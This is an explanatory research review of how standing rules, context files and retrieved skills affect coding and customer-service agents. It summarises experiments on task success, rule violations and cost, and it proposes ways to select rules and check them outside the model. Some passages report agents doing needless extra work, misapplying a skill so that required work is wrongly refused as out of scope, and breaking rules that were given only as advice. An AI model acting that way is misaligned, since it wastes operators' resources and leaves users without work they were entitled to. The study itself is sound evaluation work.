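The true effect of generated files on these tasks could plausibly range from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 2, and the effect of developers' files from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6. The experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than about 5.5 points.

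The test also covers standing guidance as a whole, rather than irrelevant rules alone. A context file typically mixes instructions that apply to the task, facts that the agent could find elsewhere in the repository, and rules for other situations. If the applicable instructions raised success by 4 points and the rules for other situations lowered it by 4, the average would not change. Measuring the harm from inapplicable rules would have required removing only those rules.

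Their follow-up experiments suggest that much of the text in the generated files repeated useful information that agents could normally get from the repositories' other documentation. When they deleted that documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average for the three agents they reran. Longer files did no worse than shorter ones, but this is only weak evidence against a large harm from extra text because the longer files belonged to different repositories.

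*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, compared two newer agents on 17 tasks from three repositories, with three runs per condition. The agents had no context file, the whole file in every prompt, or a set of files to consult when they chose. In that order, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved its tasks in 24, 25 and 25 of 45 runs, and Codex with GPT-5.5 solved its tasks in 30, 29 and 27 of 51.

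Khatri puts the effect on success at under 10 points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex. But these bounds depend on the measured differences being close to zero, and the experiment used few tasks. According to a simulation in the same paper, it would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most of the tasks were also so easy or hard that the agent always passed or always failed, whatever was in the prompt.

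Khatri inspected the tasks that agents narrowly failed. On one, the agent wrote an entire optimisation step but left a bug in it. On another, it refreshed a login only after a failure, when the task called for refreshing it in advance. These were engineering mistakes, and no fact about the repository would have prevented them. That helps explain why the useful parts of a context file did so little, but leaves open whether the irrelevant parts did harm.

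#### Skills found by search

Skills that an agent finds in a large public collection are a purer case of guidance that may not fit the task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, gave agents 84 tasks and a library of 34,198 skills. In the hardest condition, the library excluded the skills that people had written for these tasks. Each agent retrieved the five most promising of the rest. These were general-purpose skills that matched the task only partly, if at all.

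| Model | Success with no skills | Success with retrieved skills | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 38.4% | +3.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 19.8% | −2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5% | 19.7% | −0.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead an agent, and that stronger models are better at ignoring them. The gaps are too small to support either claim. With three runs per task, each figure comes from 252 runs, so Kimi's loss amounts to five runs and Qwen's to two. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two such success rates would be

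$$\sqrt{2\times\frac{0.2\times0.8}{252}}\approx0.036$$

or 3.6 points. Using the same tasks in both conditions probably makes the true figure somewhat lower, but a loss of 2 points would still be well within the range of chance. Claude's gain of 3 points is not clearly real either. It also says little about how well the model ignores bad advice in its prompt, because Claude opened a skill in only 16% of these runs.

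The evidence on task success fits two possibilities: guidance that does not apply does no harm, or it lowers success by a few points. Zhu and colleagues found drops after adding five wrong skills, but they used only 50 tasks, which is too few to settle the question. Adding short, ordinary guidance of this kind is unlikely to cause a large loss for strong agents, because such a loss would probably have shown up in the 138 tasks in CtxBench.

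### Whether idle rules lead to broken ones

None of these experiments measured whether rules that do not apply make an agent break the ones that do. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed a context file's instructions on which tools to use, but they did not test whether removing the irrelevant rules would make agents follow the others more reliably. Success rates don't measure this either, because a coding agent can pass every test while ignoring the project's conventions on naming or error messages. The nearest direct test of this effect is in *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that turns a user's corrections into standing rules. If a user tells the agent to delete its temporary files before finishing, the software records this as a rule, with its scope and exceptions, and uses it in later tasks.

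Three simulated users, each with a hidden set of preferences, corrected the agents during a learning period. The researchers then froze the resulting rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. In one condition the prompt contained every rule in the library, and in another only the rules that the software had selected as relevant to the task. The tasks came from ClawArena, which tests agents in changing information environments, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena.

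The table gives the violation rate, the share of outputs that broke at least one applicable preference. It is roughly one minus the all-rules rate.

| Tasks | Model | All rules | Selected rules | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6% | 49.8% | −4.8 |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7% | 55.5% | −3.2 |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.3% | 84.7% | −1.6 |
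| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.8% | 14.3% | −2.5 |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 14.1% | −2.8 |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 17.2% | −1.0 |

Removing the other rules made the agents a little more obedient but no better at the tasks. Their task scores changed by at most 0.6 points and fell slightly more often than they rose.

Violations fell in all six settings, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. If selection had no effect and the settings were independent, this would happen only once in 64 tries. But the settings share the same three user profiles, so they are not independent and a chance result is more likely than that. The rates also vary widely between the simulated users, with a standard deviation of almost 19 points for Luna on ClawArena with all rules. That spread does not measure the uncertainty of the difference, because the same users contribute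 to both columns.

A smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues found no benefit. They took 19 tasks from one person's real sessions with coding agents and checked whether six models followed that person's known preferences:

| Rules in the prompt | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6% |
| All 29 | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant ones | 54.0% |

Each of the six models had 29 checks, so the last two rows differ by about two checks out of 174. Agents given all 29 rules did far better than agents given none, and no worse than agents given only the relevant rules.

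Either comparison could misstate the harm from rules that do not apply. If the selection left out a rule that did apply, the agent may have broken it for that reason, which would hide part of the benefit of removing irrelevant rules. Selection also shortened the prompt, which may account for part of the benefit. On present evidence, removing rules judged irrelevant prevents between zero and about five violations per hundred outputs. This is a small reduction compared with the violations that remain, because even with selected rules the agents broke a preference in at least half of their ClawArena outputs.

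### Extra work

Context files made agents take more steps and cost more to run on SWE-bench and CtxBench. Generated files added 2.5 steps per task on SWE-bench and 3.9 on CtxBench, where a step is one action such as running a command or editing a file. They raised the cost of running the model by 20% and 23%, respectively. Developers' files added 3.3 steps per task and raised the cost by about 19%. All these increases are statistically significant, unlike the changes in success.

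One agent accounts for much of the average increase in cost. On CtxBench, generated files raised the cost of Codex with GPT-5.2 by half, from $0.38 to $0.57 a task, while the other agents' costs rose by about 11% to 16%.

Gloaguen and colleagues examined the agents' records to see what the agents spent their effort on. With a context file, the agents ran more tests and searched and read more files. They used uv, a program for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. GPT-5.2 also used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens with generated context files. The smaller GPT-5.1 mini ran several commands to find the context file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the text was already in its prompt.

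That last habit is clearly unnecessary. The extra tests are harder to judge, because a careful engineer runs tests too, but they were expensive and did not raise the success rate. When the researchers removed the section on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on CtxBench and 16% on SWE-bench, with no significant change in success.

An instruction to run the tests applies to almost any coding task, so this part of the added cost came from agents following relevant instructions rather than from irrelevant rules. The length of the file also had no clear relation to cost, which again suggests that the content of the instructions mattered more than their length.

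Khatri reports an opposite result from a 2026 study by Lulla and colleagues, in which AGENTS.md files shortened agents' running time and reduced the number of tokens they wrote. Khatri suggests that studies disagree because a task that is moderately hard for one agent may be trivial or impossible for another. That may be part of the reason, but Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues' study as one of Claude agents, when three of its four agents were from other families. The two studies also had different main outcomes, since Lulla and colleagues measured effort and Gloaguen and colleagues measured success.

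A more direct explanation is that some guidance adds work and some prevents it. The context file for opshin, a compiler in one of Khatri's repositories, warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per task. With the whole file in the prompt, it did so 2.44 times, and its running time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. These averages cover only five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the fact, so it is tentative. Codex's running time hardly changed.

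#### Where a skill makes work

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, studied cases in which a skill made an agent's work much more expensive. They ran an open-source agent with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from two collections and compared runs with different skills, or none, on the same task. Let $r_{\text{tok}}$ be the ratio of tokens used in the run under study to tokens used in the comparison run, and $r_{\text{time}}$ the same ratio for running time. If both runs succeeded, the researchers counted the case as a cost regression when

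$$\min(r_{\text{tok}},r_{\text{time}})>1\quad\text{and}\quad\max(r_{\text{tok}},r_{\text{time}})>2$$

In other words, both had to rise and at least one had to more than double. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they sorted 182 regressions by their main cause:

| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Excessive testing, rebuilding or checking | 67 |
| A heavier method of construction than needed | 30 |
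| Excessive exploration before starting | 17 |
| Extra text in the prompt | 46 |
| Installing or repairing a fragile dependency | 22 |

The first three rows cover unneeded procedure and account for 114 cases, or 63%. A typical skill ends with a checklist, and the agent works through all of it even when the change is small. The checklist is relevant to the kind of task but excessive for the one at hand, so this work is needless in a fuller sense than the work measured in CtxBench. The table does not show how common such regressions are, because the researchers started from cases with high costs.

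Extra text was the main cause in a quarter of the cases. It is the only effect that every idle rule is certain to have, because the model processes the rule again at each step. If the refund agent's 54 idle rules take 1,600 tokens and a refund takes ten steps, the model processes an extra 16,000 tokens per refund. That may matter to a shop with many customers, but it is easy to calculate in advance. There is strong evidence that guidance leads to needless actions when agents follow it, but almost none that rules do so when agents correctly leave them alone.

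### Rules applied where they should not be

The largest recorded losses come from guidance that agents acted on. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied playbooks, which are lists of lessons that an agent writes after practice tasks and keeps in its prompt. In ACE, one of the two systems studied, the agent adds lessons and never removes any, much as operators do with context files.

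Some playbooks helped a great deal. One raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on a set of household tasks from 74.9% to 97.5%. Others lowered its scores sharply. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps by writing code, the model scored 78.4 with no playbook and an average of 19.2 with its playbooks from one version of the training. The worst of these lowered its score by 69.6 points.

To find out which lessons were responsible, the researchers sorted each playbook into eight blocks by topic. On every practice run, a virtual coin toss decided whether each block went into the prompt. If $y$ is the score on a run and $z_j$ is 1 when block $j$ was present and 0 when it was absent, the effect of the block is

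$$\theta_j=\mathbb{E}[y\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid z_j=0]$$

Because the tosses are independent, the other blocks are present equally often on both sides of the subtraction, so one round of runs measures all eight blocks. The variance of each estimate is about $4\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of scores within a task and $n$ is the number of runs. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 400 runs, the standard error is 5 points, which is why the researchers tested blocks instead of single lessons.

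The most harmful block on AppWorld contained rules such as always giving a non-empty text answer when declaring a task complete. Many AppWorld tasks require no answer, and giving one is a mistake. Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer on 69.0% of these tasks with such rules in the prompt, against 37.5% without them. When the model reviewed its own lessons during training, it marked the rule about non-empty answers as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

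Strictly speaking, this rule applied to every task, because every task ends with a declaration that it is complete. Its fault is that it lacks a condition, such as "if the task asks for information". An operator who wrote "always ask why the customer is cancelling" without mentioning pending orders would create the same problem for the refund agent. The agent would be obeying the rule as written, so reading it more carefully would not help.

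The choice of lessons in these playbooks mattered much more than the number. Across the eleven ACE settings, the average score was 51.2 with whole playbooks and 50.9 with playbooks cut at random to 40% of their length. Keeping only blocks with a positive measured effect, within the same length limit, raised the average to 61.9. The random cuts removed both harmful and helpful lessons. They raised the score in the worst AppWorld setting from 19.2 to 37.8 but lowered the same model's score on the household tasks from 89.7 to 80.5.

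An instruction can also be sound in general but wrong for a particular task. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found that one of four coding agents, Codex CLI, fell from 99.0% to 67.7% on hidden tests because it applied a rule about payment-style requests to requests that the rule was not meant to cover in those tasks. It scored 100% with a neutral file of about the same length.

Dong and colleagues attributed 125 agent failures to skills. In each, the agent failed a task with one skill but passed it with no skill or a different one. Only two of these failures (1.6%) came from applying a skill that was entirely wrong for the task. In one of the two, a skill for building document-search applications led the agent to treat work on a software library as out of scope, so it never created the required files.

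In 86 cases the skill was on topic but led the agent to do part of the task wrongly or leave it out. For example, a spreadsheet task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent filled in the plain ratio, which is 100 times too small. In another 24 cases the agent put its work in the wrong place, and in 13 it relied on software or settings that did not match the test's.

The 1.6% figure does not show that inapplicable skills are harmless. Before the experiment, the researchers discarded any public skill whose name and description did not closely resemble those of the skill already supplied for the task. The agent could also decline to open a skill that looked useless. Both steps removed cases in which a plainly irrelevant skill might have done damage. One failed run alongside one successful run also cannot prove that the skill caused the failure, so the researchers read the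 records of each run and kept 125 of 315 candidates.

These results fit the earlier finding that text does the most harm when it could plausibly be useful for the task. The refund agent's rule on wholesale accounts is probably safe, because nothing about a kettle refund makes it seem relevant. A rule with a missing or vague condition is a greater risk, and one an operator might overlook, because it can change what the agent does in every conversation.

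### An experiment that varies only the idle rules

None of these studies varied only the number of inapplicable rules while keeping the agent, the tasks and the applicable rules fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues added or removed whole files, and Zhou and colleagues used software to decide which rules applied. Islam and colleagues varied only the number of inapplicable rules, but they used logic puzzles with a single correct conclusion, so they could not measure policy violations or wasted work.

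The refund agent would suit such an experiment. The tester writes a few hundred refund requests to which the same six rules apply, and a pool of 54 rules that apply to none of them. Each conversation includes the six rules and 0, 6, 18 or all 54 from the pool. When only 6 or 18 are included, the tester draws them at random for each conversation, so that one badly worded rule does not distort the results for that level. The six applicable rules keep the same wording and positions throughout.

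Before running anything, two people should check that no rule in the pool ever changes the correct response. This includes conditions that the agent could trigger itself, such as a rule that covers only long replies. The tester then records four things:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Task failure | Share of conversations in which the customer does not get the right refund |
| Broken applicable rules | Per-rule and all-rules rates for the six rules |
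| Needless work | Tool calls and tokens written in conversations that succeed |
| Misapplied rules | Actions that only a rule from the pool would call for |

The experiment has to be large, because the likely effects are small. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the all-rules rate from 90% to 87%, the number of independent conversations at each level is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90\times0.10+0.87\times0.13)}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}770$$

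or some 7,000 conversations for all four levels. Repeated runs of the same request are not fully independent, so the total may need to be higher. A fifth group, with the six rules and neutral text as long as the other 54, would show how much of any fall comes from length.

The operator could use the change in obedience across the levels to decide whether to remove rules or rewrite one. If obedience falls steadily as the number of rules that do not apply rises from 0 to 54, removing any of them helps a little. If obedience stays flat except in conversations that include a particular rule, such as the one on cancelling a pending order, rewriting that rule's condition may help as much as removing the other 53.

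## Whether an agent should carry all its rules or select them for each task

The refund agent's 54 inapplicable rules may do a little harm, which the shop could avoid through rule selection. This means choosing which standing rules to put in the model's prompt before it acts. A program or a second model would read the customer's message about the kettle and pick out the six rules that apply, though it might miss one of them.

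The best argument for carrying all 60 rules is that a selector can't leave out a rule the agent needs. If a customer mentions halfway through a refund that she bought the kettle on a wholesale account, the rule on wholesale accounts is already in the prompt. Selection errors are also hard to notice, because nothing in the conversation shows that a rule was missing. And the benefit of selection may be small. In the TellOnce experiments, leaving out rules judged irrelevant prevented at most about five violations per hundred outputs.

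A short list, on the other hand, contains fewer rules that the agent could apply by mistake and gives it less text to process at every step. This saving grows with the size of the full collection. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave agents a library with 1,000 irrelevant skills. The agents read an average of 1.95 million tokens per task when their prompts listed every skill, but about 0.5 million when a separate step first cut the list to five or fewer.

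Anthropic's advice combines the two approaches by adding skills, which the agent selects itself while it works on the task, to a minimal permanent prompt. According to Liu, Chen and Zhang, the model first sees only the name and a short description of each skill, and opens the full document if it judges the skill relevant. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex also supports skills.

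### Similar rules and applicable rules

Selection software usually looks for text on the same subject as the task. An embedding model turns each piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector for the customer's message and $\mathbf{r}$ the vector for a rule, their similarity is

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{r})=\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{|\mathbf{x}|\,|\mathbf{r}|}$$

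The software puts the rules with the highest scores in the prompt.

A high score means that a rule is about the same thing as the message, but the shop needs to know whether the rule's condition is met. Suppose the customer writes that she ordered the kettle by mistake, no longer needs it and wants her money back. The rule on cancelling a pending order would probably score very high because it names both of those reasons, but it doesn't apply because the kettle has arrived. The rule that the agent may make only one tool call at a time applies even though it has nothing in common with her message.

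*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) gives an example from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. For a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization", a similarity search returns passages on how to describe political movements. The rule that applies, which covers stating disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice, shares little wording with the sentence.

### The applicability matcher

Sun and colleagues therefore built a matcher that checks conditions. Before any task arrives, it converts the rule document into separate rules in five steps:

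1. A language model copies out every passage that tells somebody what to do or avoid.
2. It splits the passages until each piece has one condition and one action.
3. It rewrites each piece so that a reader could check the condition against an input and carry out the action. For example, "the text is biased" becomes a condition about a sentence that passes judgment in the author's own voice.
4. It compares rules that share a subject label, merges duplicates and flags conflicts.
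5. An ordinary program checks that each rule's source text is really in the document, and discards the rule if it finds no match.

When a task arrives, a judge model considers the rules one at a time. It answers yes or no to a single question, whether the input satisfies the rule's condition. For an input $x$ and rules $r_1,\dots,r_M$, the selected set is

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\{\,r_i:\ \text{judge}(x,\text{condition}_i)=\text{yes}\,\}$$

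The refund agent's 60 rules would need 60 separate judgments. Sun and colleagues avoid putting all the rules in one question because they expect the rules to interfere with one another, which is the problem selection is supposed to solve.

The judge is given a rule's name, condition and labels, but not its action. According to Sun and colleagues, a judge that is also given an appealing action tends to choose the rule even when the condition doesn't hold. Suppose the shop has a rule that the agent should offer a refund if a parcel is lost. The customer with the kettle wants a refund, so a judge given the whole rule might choose it for that reason. Giving the judge only "the parcel is lost" removes that reason.

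This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. In the nearest comparison, they showed the judge the action and also changed the question to whether the rule was plausibly useful. The success rate on Wikipedia sentences fell from 68.2% to 63.6%, and either change could have caused the drop.

Finally, a model carries out the task with a prompt that includes the actions of the selected rules but not their conditions. Sun and colleagues withhold the conditions so that this model does not repeat the selection. But if a rule was wrongly selected, the model cannot see the condition that would have exposed the error.

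### What the matcher achieved

The main test used 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as breaking the neutrality policy. Two models rewrote them, and another model judged whether each rewrite fixed the problem:

| Rules in the prompt | Fixed by DeepSeek-V4 | Fixed by Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Best result from similarity search | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
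| Rules chosen by the matcher | 68.2% | 64.5% |

The matcher beat including every rule by five sentences for DeepSeek-V4 and two for Qwen3-30B. The comparison may also be uneven, because the prompts with all rules contained 131 rules, while the five preparation steps produced 119. Two people rated rewrites of 40 of the sentences and judged the problem fixed in 92.4% of cases with the matcher, 85.0% with all rules and 65.0% with similarity search. Only the matcher's lead over similarity search was statistically significant.

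Part of the matcher's lead over similarity search may come from the number of rules it supplied. When both methods chose from the same set of rules, Qwen3-30B fixed 64.5% of the sentences with the matcher and 54.2% with similarity search. But the matcher supplied about 33 rules on average, and the search only 21. Qwen3-30B did almost as well with every rule in the prompt, so it may have benefited just from seeing more of the policy.

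The results were closer on 164 programming problems in which the code had to follow PEP 8, a style guide for Python. DeepSeek-V4's average style score was 9.36 out of 10 with the matcher and 9.32 with all 127 rules. Many of these rules depend on what the code contains, and the judge has to decide which ones apply before the code is written.

In the third test, DeepSeek-V4 judged whether 156 sets of basketball transactions were legal under the NBA's labour agreement. It answered 44.2% correctly with the matcher, 39.7% with all 195 rules and 42.9% with no rules. The matcher's advantage over the full set came entirely from problems with a single transaction, where the model got 40 of 61 right with the matcher and 31 with all the rules. Finding the rules helps less when the hard part is working out how they combine, and on problems with two transactions the model got 25 of 69 right with the matcher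 and 27 with all the rules.

Rewriting the rules with checkable conditions may matter as much as selecting them. When Sun and colleagues skipped the rewriting, DeepSeek-V4's success on the Wikipedia sentences fell by 4.6 points, and Qwen3-30B's success on the basketball problems fell by 6.7 points. The judge also chose more rules, because vague conditions are easy to satisfy. An operator could rewrite the rules and still keep them all in the prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

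The researchers themselves say that selection adds little when all the rules fit comfortably in the prompt, as the refund agent's 60 rules do. The agent would also have to match rules more than once. The judge must answer no if it lacks the information to decide, and at the start of a conversation nobody has looked up the order's status or mentioned a dent in the kettle. The software would have to repeat the 60 judgments as facts came in, or it would miss rules that start to apply partway through.

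### How often selection fails

Agents that select skills while they work often fail to open any. Liu, Chen and Zhang used 82 tasks that each come with the skills needed for them, then added irrelevant skills to the library. Let $G$ be the set of needed skills and $L$ the set that the agent opened. The agent's recall is

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|G\cap L|}{|G|}$$

With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the average recall of three open-weight models fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. The researchers also gave the same models the same libraries and asked them to choose skills without doing the task. The table compares the two tests. Its middle columns cover a slightly larger set of 86 tasks, so their figures differ a little from those above.

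| Irrelevant skills | Recall while doing the task | Runs that opened no skill | Recall when only choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 9.2% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 13.0% | 91.5% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 27.6% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The models could therefore recognise most of the right skills, but often didn't open them while working on something else. They rarely opened a wrong skill instead.

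The content of the irrelevant skills lowered recall more than the length of the list did. On ten of the tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of the 1,000 irrelevant skills with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. Recall rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, compared with 73.5% on the same tasks with no extra skills. Replacing only the descriptions raised recall almost as much. Telling the agent to consider its skills before starting raised it to only 44.6%.

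Choosing the skills in a separate step before the task helped more. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three tries from 38.6% to 51.6%, the same as with no irrelevant skills. However, the step gave agents only 1.78 of the 2.52 skills a task needed on average, and it took a median of 19 seconds.

Stronger models can succeed without the skills, so measuring only their success rate can miss the problem. In a smaller test with 37 tasks, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 81.3% to 30.9% but lowered its success rate by less than three points.

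Han and colleagues found that models missed skills even in much smaller libraries. They tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with one relevant skill. As the library grew from one skill to 30, most of the drop in performance came between one and ten. In most failures with the larger libraries, the model opened no skill. The software around the model could also make a large difference. GLM-5.1 opened the right skill in 32% of tasks in Claude Code but 71% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 97% in both.

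Models did not always follow a skill they had opened. Even the best models scored only 0.64 out of 1 for carrying out the required steps after opening the right skill. Putting the skill's full text in the prompt from the start made models more likely to use it, but hardly improved how well they followed it. Some models also opened skills unnecessarily. In 53 tasks that were on a skill's topic but didn't need it, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made most of the mistakes in cases where models disagreed.

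*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents select rules instead of skills. In its 240 cases, which cover subjects such as tax, procurement and cybersecurity, agents must search the original rule documents and several files of facts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol did best at identifying the applicable rules, scoring 62.47 out of 100. A judge model scores both the choice of rules and the agent's account of how they depend on one another, so this figure is not the share of rules found. Typical mistakes were overlooking background rules, such as how to set the tax year, and merging rules that apply in different circumstances.

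Better rule selection would solve only part of this problem. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 55.29 when it had to find and apply the rules itself, and 60.43 when Yuan and colleagues gave it the correct rules and their connections. The gain was only about 5 points, even though choosing the wrong rules was the earliest decisive error in 54.9% of its failures. This may be because many of those cases would have failed anyway when the model applied the rules.

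Missing a skill also does less harm than missing a rule. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared paired runs with and without access to skills. Access improved the outcome in about 14% of pairs, worsened it in about 8% and made no clear difference in the rest. A capable agent can often work out a procedure for itself, but it cannot deduce a rule such as a shop's policy of sending refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

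### The break-even point

Suppose the refund agent follows each applicable rule 90% of the time when all 60 are in the prompt, and 96% of the time when the list is short. These numbers are invented. Let $r$ be the selector's recall, the share of applicable rules that it finds, and assume that the agent always breaks a rule that the selector misses. Selection improves the per-rule rate only if

$$0.96\,r>0.90\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r>0.9375$$

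Across 100 refunds, a rule applies 600 times. An agent with the full list obeys 540 times. With a selector that finds 90% of the applicable rules, it obeys about 518 times, and with one that finds 98%, about 564 times. Missing one applicable rule in ten therefore does more harm than including the 54 inapplicable rules.

The agent may also obey a rule it can't see. It might ask for an explicit "yes" before a refund simply out of habit. If it obeys a missing rule with probability $b$, and if $f$ and $s$ are its per-rule rates with the full and short lists, selection pays when

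$$rs+(1-r)b>f\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r>\frac{f-b}{s-b}$$

| Rate with the full list | Rate with a short list | Recall needed if missed rules are always broken | Recall needed if missed rules are obeyed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 93.75% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 92% | 97.8% | 95.2% |
| 95% | 96% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

The bottom two rows are probably more realistic, since the measured benefit of removing inapplicable rules is small. In those rows, the required recall is above the 91.5% that models achieved when choosing skills from a library with only ten irrelevant ones. Rules may be easier or harder to select than skills, and Sun and colleagues scored the finished work, not how many applicable rules their matcher found.

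If the shop cares how often the agent obeys all six rules, it also matters whether the selector's misses fall in the same conversations. With the full list, the agent obeys all six in about 53% of refund conversations ($0.9^6$). Suppose a selector finds all six rules in 90% of these conversations and none in the rest. The agent then obeys all six in about 70% ($0.9\times0.96^6$), even though the per-rule rate falls from 90% to 86%.

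The shop can measure a selector's recall before adopting it. Two people mark which rules applied in 200 past refunds, and the shop counts how many of those rules the selector finds. With six rules per refund, that gives 1,200 checks and a standard error of about 0.7 points for a recall near 94%. The true uncertainty is larger if the selector keeps missing the same rule.

### Keeping the costly rules

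The break-even calculation treats all breaches as equally bad, but a refund to a stranger's card costs the shop far more than an unconfirmed order number. Suppose it loses $100 if the agent fails to establish who the customer is or sends the money to the wrong place, and $2 if it breaks any of the other four rules. Suppose also that the selector finds 92% of the applicable rules, and that the agent always breaks the ones it misses:

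| Rules in the prompt | Costly rules obeyed | Other rules obeyed | Expected loss per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 90% | 90% | $20.80 |
| Only those selected | 88.3% | 88.3% | $24.29 |
| The two costly rules, plus those selected | 96% | 88.3% | $8.93 |

Selecting all the rules task by task, with none kept permanently, is the worst option here. Keeping just two rules in every prompt and selecting the rest is much better than carrying all 60. The shop will also have rules that are costly to break in other situations, such as changes of address. If it keeps eight of those in every prompt too, and the rate at which the agent follows each rule falls in proportion, the expected loss rises only to about $11.

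To decide whether to include a rule, compare the loss it may prevent with the harm it does by lengthening the list. Let $p$ be the probability that the rule applies, $c$ the cost of breaking it, and $h$ the expected cost of the extra breaches of other rules that its presence causes. The rule belongs in the prompt if

$$p\,c\,s>h$$

In this example, 54 extra rules lower the per-rule rate by 6 points, or about 0.11 points each. Breaching all six applicable rules would cost $208, so $h$ is about $0.23. A rule that costs $100 to breach is then worth including if there is even a 0.24% chance that it applies, whereas a $2 rule needs a chance of about 12%. Few selectors could be confident enough that a costly rule doesn't apply, so it is simpler to keep such a rule in every prompt.

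The matcher's instruction to answer no in doubtful cases would therefore be wrong for this shop. It may be reasonable for editing Wikipedia, where leaving out a rule usually results in little worse than a poor rewrite. If inapplicable rules do no measurable harm, $h$ is close to zero and the shop should keep all 60 rules.

### Checking rules outside the model

Software can enforce some rules without relying on the model to follow them. The shop's payment software can block a refund unless the order's status is "delivered" and the money is going to the original payment method or an existing gift card. These checks work whether or not the rules are in the prompt, so a long list of rules or a bad selector can't weaken them.

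*ContextCov* (2026) describes software that builds such checks for coding agents from their context files. It splits a file along its headings, so that a rule keeps the context of the section it came from. A language model clarifies each rule, and the software sorts it into one of four groups and writes a check in Python:

| Kind of rule | How the software checks it |
|---|---|
| What the agent may do, such as which commands it may run | Intercepts the action as the agent works |
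| How the code must be written | Analyses the structure of the code |
| How parts of the project may depend on one another | Analyses a graph of the project |
| Project design that needs interpretation | Asks a language model to judge |

When someone edits the context file, the software regenerates only the checks that the edit affects.

Blocking an action is more reliable than asking an agent to avoid it. In Dhuri's tests of coding agents, a filter outside the model stopped every forbidden request that reached it, and Dhuri concluded that the rules file was only advice. The agent still needs to know why an action failed, or it may keep trying. That explanation can go in the error message, so the agent reads it only when an action is blocked.

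Programs are poor at checking rules about meaning, tone, or whether an explanation was clear. The payment software can confirm that the customer sent a message before the refund, but it can't easily determine whether "fine, whatever" was an explicit "yes" to the details listed. A language model could judge such things, but it would also make mistakes.

A badly written check can also block correct work or miss a violation. Han and colleagues wrote programs to score their agents, but some of the text searches matched filenames that an agent had only mentioned. They changed the programs to examine the agent's recorded tool calls instead. The shop should likewise check the refund request itself, and test each check on past conversations that kept the rule and others that broke it.

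### Repeating rules near the end of the prompt

If a rule is costly to break and a program can't check it, the shop could repeat it near the end of the prompt. As a conversation grows, the customer's latest message gets further from the system prompt, and a reminder puts the rule close to that message again. Such reminders made models follow instructions considerably better in MMMT-IF, the test in which requirements build up over a conversation.

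Those reminders also collected scattered requirements in one place. The refund agent's rules are already together in the system prompt, so it would probably gain less. Reminders can also have side effects. They made MiniMax-M2.7 worse at following the notes it needed.

Repeating one 30-token rule adds little to the cost of processing a refund, but repeating all 60 would double the list that selection was meant to shorten. The shop should therefore repeat only a few rules that are especially harmful to break, such as the one requiring an explicit "yes", and compare how often the agent breaks each of the 60 rules with and without the reminder.
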